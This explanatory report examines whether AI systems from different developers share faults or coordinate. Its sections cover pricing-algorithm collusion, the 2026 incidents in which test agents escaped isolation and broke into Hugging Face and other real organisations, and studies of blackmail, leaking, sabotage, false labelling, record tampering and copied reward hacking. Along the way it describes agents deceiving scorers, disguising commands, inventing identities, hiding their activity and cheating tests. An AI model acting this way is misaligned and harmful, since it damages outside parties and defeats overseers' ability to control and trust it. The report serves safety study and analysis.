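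To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited for prices to settle and then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. For example, it dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

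After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. The further cuts make sense as a punishment, but not as a simple drift back to the old prices. The programs never learned to punish forever, a strategy common in economic theory. Both experimented at random, so under that strategy one of them would soon have started a permanent price war.

### German petrol stations

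Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in several ways within four weeks, for example by changing prices more often each day and reacting faster to rivals. Most of these abrupt changes came in mid-2017.

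Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. To account for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, since head offices often help their stations pay for new technology. The table gives the estimates from the 2020 version of their paper.

| Local market | Change in margins |
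|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 38% higher |

Stations without local competitors did not gain, which suggests that the software did not raise margins simply by predicting demand better. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests learning. By then, stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

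The 38% figure was 28% in the first working paper by Assad and co-authors. Two of the four researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), later estimated about 15% for adopters on average and almost 40% where there are only two or three local stations and all of them adopt.

But some competing stations may have used the same pricing software. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they can't see which program each station used, so they can't tell whether rival programs learned to coordinate or a shared program coordinated the stations' prices.

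Evidence from Sweden is less worrying. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) used direct information on which stations used which software, and found somewhat lower average margins at stations using AI. But only a handful of stations used AI, so we can learn little from the Swedish data about what happens when neighbouring rivals both adopt it.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without first learning the market over many thousands of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a computer program.

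Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed by a few lines. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits were close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes went above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, an index of 0.55. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since agents given the first instructions also knew, when asked, that lower prices increase sales.

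The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then went back to earlier points in the sessions and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

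The evidence that these agents punish undercutting is weaker than for Q-learning. With the first wording, a fall of 0.10 in the rival's price predicted a fall of only about 0.01 in the agent's next price. A response that small would hardly deter undercutting, although reactions to large cuts could be stronger than this average. When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different wordings, the firm with the reminder about undercutting earned more than its rival. Some of the high prices may therefore come from excessive caution, which a more aggressive competitor could exploit.

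Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first wording. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, which gives an index of 0.43.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that pairs of patient agents sustain high prices, but that differences between the agents weaken collusion. A difference in model size alone has little effect. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, pushed prices below the competitive level and close to cost. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that prices also depend on how firms deploy the agents, so an auditor who checked only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

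People can disrupt collusion too. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to let a collusive algorithm set their prices. Many did, but they often overrode it or undercut its prices, and the experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithm helped firms collude. Firms that knew such software was profitable might override it less often.

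### Is it collusion, and would it happen in practice?

Q-learning is slow. At a typical setting in the 2020 experiment, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in advance. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

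Faster learning methods weaken the objection further. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) finds that a more modern method can reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six months at five minutes a round. In 36% of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Where punishments didn't support the high prices, undercutting typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent.

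A more serious problem is that Calvano and colleagues' results, though they hold across a wide range of settings, come from one family of algorithms, Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports that Q-learning programs don't collude if they explore enough, and that there is little evidence that firms commonly use them. Another review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), describes a test in which a faster-learning program exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. The German data partly address this objection, because they come from the software that stations actually used.

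High prices may also result from a failure to learn. A Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, so its estimates for other prices can be badly out of date. If it tried a low price while its rival was also charging a low price, it may have recorded a poor result and rarely tried that price again. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Asker and colleagues that trace high prices to this way of updating. Some economists therefore reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments, while *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses it for any prices above the competitive level.

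Calvano and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the conditions that collusion needs. Programs that gave little weight to the future had an index of only 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the limited set of prices available. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a rival for cutting its price, also priced close to the competitive level. In about half of the main sessions, each program's strategy was an exact best response to the other's, and the average loss from imperfect strategies was 0.2% of profits. Poor learning therefore cannot explain most of the high prices in this experiment. The cause affects how long high prices last, because a firm has good reason to replace a program that is making a mistake but little reason to replace one that is colluding successfully.

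### Agreement and parallel conduct

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements to fix prices. It generally allows parallel conduct, in which each firm decides for itself to match the others, as when petrol station managers read each other's signs. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities look for communication because it is hard to prove that high prices result from collusion, and because authorities cannot observe the rules people have in mind when they coordinate.

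Programs that learn to collude leave no communication for investigators to find. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that independently adopts pricing software would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if the result is a collusive price. The firm also might not know what its software was doing. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

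Algorithmic pricing is easier to challenge in court when rivals share software. In July 2026 a US appeals court considered a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through a program called Rainmaker. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), describes allegations that the hotels fed private data on rates and occupancy into the program and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The court found the claim of a conspiracy plausible, even without direct communication between the hotels. It reasoned that a person who collected every firm's confidential pricing strategy and told each what to charge would be breaking the law, so software that does the same may be unlawful too. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to two separate programs that use only public prices.

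Regulators could test pricing software in ways they could never test a manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's program and test how it reacts to price cuts in a simulated market. Clark and Ershov propose running similar tests before firms use the software. Language models would be harder to test, since a few words in the instructions can change the result.

Competition law's focus on agreements can also work against safety. AI companies might break the law by agreeing to slow down, but would not break it by racing without an agreement. Some companies have asked for an exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

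### From high prices to loss of control

The pricing experiments show that separate firms can charge close to monopoly prices without communicating, making an agreement or intending to coordinate. Their programs only need to observe and react to each other repeatedly. If AI systems from different companies came to act together in the same way, an investigator who searched for messages between them would find none.

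The incentives are very different, however. A pricing program learns to charge more because high prices repeatedly bring in more profit. No company profits from losing control of AI, so no similar reward would train companies to bring it about.

In one respect, the comparison favours having several developers. Pricing programs escape a prisoner's dilemma by colluding, which harms their customers. Racing AI companies are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma that harms everyone, so their equivalent of collusion, mutual restraint, would benefit the public. The programs hold back, react to a rival's move and then return to cooperation, which resembles how Fudenberg and Koh hope AI companies will pace themselves. But the programs learned this over hundreds of thousands of rounds in which mistakes did little harm, and they could see every price at once. AI companies can hide their most capable models,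 and they could not learn from repeated disasters.

Pricing algorithms are a closer comparison for AI systems that might tolerate each other's misconduct. If each system did better when the others didn't report its misconduct, the systems could in principle all learn to stay silent without communicating, much as pricing algorithms reach high prices. The pricing studies cannot show whether frontier systems have goals that such silence would serve, because people gave the pricing programs their goal. Experiments on whether AI agents copy or protect each other are a more direct test.

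In German markets with two petrol stations, one station without the pricing software was enough to keep margins from rising. A single sound AI system might similarly protect against a faulty one, but only if it could detect the misconduct and either stop it or alert someone who could, which is much harder than charging less for petrol.

Algorithmic collusion also resembles the gradual handover of decisions to AI, since each program does what its owner wants. It falls well short of a loss of control because a firm can still switch its pricing program off, though it has little reason to while the program makes money.

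## AI agents that attacked outside systems at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment meant to contain them during a cybersecurity test. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic later searched its records and found that its models had also broken into outside organisations. In every case the agents' runs ended or people shut them down, so nobody lost control permanently. But the incidents offer some evidence on whether rival developers' systems fail for the same reasons.

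### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of data called the "flag". OpenAI reduced its safeguards to measure what the models could do. From 7 July, it started tens of thousands of agents. It did not intend them to reach the internet or communicate with each other.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which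 was already public.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended weakness is useless in 30–40% of its programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the agents' method, so the attack didn't help them.

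The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a first note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the affected server, which wipes the message board, and agents create a new one |
| 10 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
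| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and gain administrator access to a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. The OpenAI leaders who handled the server problem in July never learned how significant the May observations were. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

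Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% joined the attack. A few refused, and one called it "clearly unethical". In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents disguised some of their commands. The disguised commands were small trials of a way to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign that the agents meant to deceive people.

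OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and restricted access to the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. A campaign for a wider slowdown followed.

METR's investigation has important limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which left out the May warnings and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. All the information about the causes in training comes from OpenAI.

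### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins by its Claude models. Anthropic later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake.

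- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It realised that the company was real but carried on, downloading user data and deleting records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued.
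- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task.

All four tests came from Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for several developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website. Models from several of Irregular's customers then attacked the site.

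The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a separate incident during 122 runs of a test in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

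| Case | Task | Conduct | Severity | Discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Exploit known software weaknesses | About 700 agents attacked together | Deep access, some private data taken | Hugging Face's defenders, then an OpenAI alert | OpenAI paused training and tightened isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Find flags in fictional networks | Single agents attacked real systems | Data taken and, in one incident, records deleted | Anthropic's review of old transcripts | Anthropic stopped cyber tests and engaged METR to investigate |
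| OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular | Find flags in fictional networks | Models broke into real systems | OpenAI's model entered one site, Meta's an unnamed organisation | Irregular's investigation | Irregular cut off internet access |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at AISI | Find a flag in simulated networks | Malicious code, fake identities | No known harm | Alert about unusual data transfers | AISI stopped the tests within an hour |

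In a milder case, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot found a way online during a test and copied the answers without hacking anyone, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

### Shared methods, haste or coincidence?

Many incidents became public in one summer, but they may have happened months apart. Anthropic's earliest dates from January, and Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Companies could easily miss such rare events for months and then find several at once.

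The Irregular cases were not independent accidents either. One supplier's mistakes exposed three competing developers to the same danger, so having separate companies gave little protection. But this kind of common cause is easy to remove, and Irregular removed it by cutting off access. The supplier's mistakes cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face or the AISI incident, which took place in other test environments.

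In those cases, as in Irregular's, the testers switched off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, and nobody watched closely enough while the tests ran. The tasks were also often impossible or seemed so. Many ExploitGym tasks had no valid solution, two of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets, and AISI's instructions sometimes led agents to believe they had to go beyond the permitted systems. However, AISI notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

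The evidence that similar training made the models reckless is mixed. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden systems increasingly often during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that training rewarded this. It thinks the unauthorised messages came from training agents to work in teams. Anthropic identified a different pattern, which it calls biased reasoning, in Mythos 5. The model dismissed evidence that its targets were real and kept attacking in reruns with clearer evidence, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but it did not become more common during training, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

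AISI's test comes closest to a direct comparison of the models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. If similar training caused these actions, it does not make all models equally dangerous. The runs were not fully independent, though, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

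In one of these links, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic was the only other developer whose model took unauthorised actions in the test. The token was only a minor help and the attempt failed, but the case shows that systems from different developers can build on each other's misconduct without anyone planning it.

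Anthropic found that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence in the four incidents in Irregular's tests. But at AISI, Mythos 5 publicly offered to collaborate with other agents and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Haste may also have contributed. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and OpenAI resumed its tests in July before it understood what the message board meant. But neither has said that a deadline caused its mistakes. AISI sells no AI and has no commercial rivals, yet it also failed to monitor its agents properly, and it admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. This kind of failure can therefore happen without rivalry between companies, though rivalry could still make it more likely.

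Different evidence would be needed to separate these explanations:

- **Shared methods.** Researchers could give several developers' models the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, then change one feature at a time, such as whether training rewards a model for stopping safely. If the same change reduced misconduct in every company's models, a shared cause would be likely. Controlled tests of shared faults have begun to do similar work.
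- **Haste.** Internal records could show whether staff proposed better isolation or monitoring and managers postponed it to meet a release date. It would also help to know whether lapses become more common just before releases.
- **Coincidence.** If investigators traced each failure to a different fault, and fixing one company's fault would have done nothing for the others, coincidence would be the better explanation.

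Anthropic has run part of the first test on its own models. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Training can evidently change the behaviour a great deal, but comparing one company's models can't show whether its rivals' models share the fault.

### One company's lapse or everyone's problem?

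Anthropic's Dario Amodei says every company should act as if the Hugging Face incident were its own. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it found break-ins by its agents only when it looked for them after a rival's disclosure. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

The attack could also be seen as OpenAI's lapse. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks and left its monitoring off, and no other developer has disclosed an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents. In July, Anthropic also distinguished its own incidents from OpenAI's. It pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape, while Claude had used an open connection, and it described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later withdrew that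 judgement, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

The scale of the attack looks specific to OpenAI, but agents at other companies also seem willing to attack real systems to finish a task. Amodei's advice to check old transcripts is therefore the safer policy, even if the causes turn out to differ, because checking is a far smaller burden on a company than an overlooked break-in.

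The incidents also give some support to the view that several developers are safer than one. Hugging Face's defenders stopped the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review, which exposed the fault at Irregular that had affected OpenAI and Meta. A single developer would have had no rival's disclosure to learn from. But this protection worked only after the agents had attacked, and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing.

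### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The replies might show whether haste contributed to the attacks, if they include internal records and the Commission publishes them.

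Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and some argue that an exemption for research excludes such testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month, but the decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

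## Tests of whether models from different developers fail and act together

If AI systems from different companies fail for different reasons, those working properly may be able to catch the faulty ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues that this could work even if no single system were trustworthy. A person could ask several AI systems with different training the same question, then ask others to criticise the answers. One honest critic could be enough to expose a deceptive answer.

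Drexler lists conditions that make such collusion harder in deliberately designed systems. Nobody designed the AI industry, so the right-hand column of the table is only a rough comparison with it.

| Feature | Collusion is harder with | Frontier AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Many | A few leading developers |
| Similarity | Different histories and opposed aims | Similar training, rival commercial aims |
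| Communication | Few channels | Agents that can meet online |
| Repetition | Single decisions that others can't observe | Long tasks and repeated contact |
| Defectors | Failure if even one system refuses | Depends on whether people act on a warning |

A common objection is that systems much more capable than people would cooperate whenever they all stood to gain, whatever obstacles people put in their way. They might not need to exchange messages if each could predict how the others would reason. Drexler answers that the objection has to hold for every possible arrangement, because his argument needs only some of them to prevent collusion. Experiments on current models can't settle this, but they can test whether different developers' systems have different faults and how the systems react to each other's misconduct.

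Such experiments have produced three kinds of result that are easy to confuse:

- **Similar faults.** Systems that have never met make the same mistake.
- **Imitation.** A system misbehaves because it has seen another one do so.
- **Cooperation against people.** Systems help each other to defeat human wishes.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "monoculture collapse", its term for shared faults, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors. Keeping systems apart would stop them from imitating each other, but it would not remove the faults they already share.

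### The same wrong answers

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on each of two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
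|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same developer. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 2 percentage points more if they come from the same company. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, predicted agreement rises to about 74%, even when they come from different companies. The most capable models therefore make the most similar errors.

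Some of this agreement may come from the questions. The random baseline is calculated as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. And if the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same mistake.

A rival's model can be a useful check even if the two models share some errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions, independently, so that both are wrong on 4%. If one checks the other by comparing answers, it misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer. That happens on 1.3% of questions if wrong answers agree a third of the time, as they would with random mistakes, and on 2.4% if they agree 60% of the time. In the second case, the check misses almost twice as many errors but still catches 88% of the other model's errors. It would catch fewer if the models also tended to be wrong on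 the same questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The group's failure rate therefore depends heavily on how people combine the models. It is almost 16% if the correct models have to outvote the others, and 1.6% if one correct model is enough to prevent a failure. The lower rate also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer when only one model gives it.

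Adding more models may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of AI judges with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of *n* judges have a correlation of ρ with one another, the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3.

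### The same misconduct

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested for deliberate attempts to resist human control, which are very different from wrong exam answers. It put 16 models from several developers through the same fictional scenarios. In the main one, a model managed a company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was abandoning that goal and would replace the model the same day. It also learned that the executive responsible was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. In another scenario, a supposed rival company asked the model for secret defence documents.

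Anthropic ran each test 100 times per model. The table gives results for one model from each of seven developers.

| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking documents, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% | 99% |
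| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The first column of results suggests that models from most of the industry share a fault, and the other two show that its triggers differ between models. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no goal to defend, while Claude Opus 4 usually continued. Models from the same company also differed greatly. In the first test, Claude Haiku 3.5 used blackmail 10% of the time and GPT-4o 15%, far less often than Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

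The main criticism is that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote them to make Claude misbehave, and removed harmless options, for example by making the chief executive unreachable. When it removed both the threat and the goal conflict, the only misconduct was one leak by Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often models would misbehave in practice. But Anthropic had tuned the scenarios only on Claude models, so the high rates in other companies' models are good evidence of a shared weakness.

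Google DeepMind researchers later traced much of this kind of behaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when the researchers left out such language. Such prompts can't fully explain Anthropic's results, because several models resorted to blackmail without being assigned a goal.

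Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, followed up with new scenarios and newer models. The faults they found differed more between developers. The table covers three of them:

- **Sabotage.** The model secretly altered an AI experiment it objected to.
- **Tampering.** It changed company records in a way that could hide evidence against the company's founder.
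- **False labels.** It labelled another model's refusal as obedience, after learning that an honest label would help train such refusals away.

| Model | Sabotage | Tampering | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 5% | 85% | 14% |

None of these models behaved well in all three tests, but in each test at least one rarely or never misbehaved. Drexler's argument depends on this kind of difference. A company that relied only on Claude to label such refusals would get many false labels, and a rival's model would correct most of them.

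The differences may be smaller than they look. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios in which particular models failed, and they searched harder for some models' weaknesses than for others'. The labelling test used refusals by a Claude model on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. The first two columns are based on only 20 runs per model.

A fault shared by different companies' models may not stay shared. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing the original blackmail behaviour in Claude. Unless other companies make similar changes, such progress makes faults across the industry less common and more varied.

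### Why separately built models are alike

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that models from different companies can share blind spots if the companies use similar data, designs and training techniques. Shared data is the simplest cause. Developers train on much of the same public text, so a popular misconception can reach all their models, as can stories in which an AI resists being switched off.

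Similar training methods can produce the same fault in different models even if the models don't share training data. Many developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code. An automated test usually determines whether the code has succeeded, so a model may learn to cheat on the test. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta in this way, after giving them documents about how the testing software worked. All four learned to cheat, but they tended to use different tricks.

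*Distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is a more direct link between companies. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, including the mistakes, so two students of the same teacher can share faults even if neither company has seen the other's model. For example, if each student independently picks up 80% of the teacher's errors, they will have about 64% of them in common.

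Kim and colleagues found one pair of models that may have a hidden connection of this kind. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Distillation could explain such a close match, but so could a common base model.

The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes to shared faults. If distillation were the main cause, companies could make their models' faults more independent by not training on the outputs of other companies' models. This would help much less if the main cause were public text or reinforcement learning, which nearly every company uses.

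### Cheating that spreads on contact

Models with different faults can still become alike by copying each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

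In many of the experiments, agents could see their teammates' earlier code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The results below come from several experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest code | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
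| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat without a label and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The labels made a large difference, which suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. Telling agents in one sentence that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests had a similar effect. Of 68 agents that read this sentence and worked alone, 30 cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. Of 68 agents that worked in teams but saw neither the sentence nor any teammate's code, only 4 cheated. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because these showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

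The effect was mostly short-lived. In the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see six neighbours' work. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

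Vaid's results provide little evidence about whether cheating spreads between different companies' models, because about 80% of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna and five of the six frontier models came from OpenAI. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat, but two small open models from Meta and Alibaba copied the cheat.

Hu and colleagues tested directly whether cheating can spread between models from different developers. They gave models ten pieces of code, all written for other tasks, by a small Alibaba model that had learned to fool the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. Cheating can therefore spread from a small model to much stronger models from other companies.

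How often models copy cheats varies within both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied them, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 almost never copied them, but GPT-5.6 Luna usually did. The tests were different, though, and Hu and colleagues point out that a model may have a low rate because it failed to understand the cheat.

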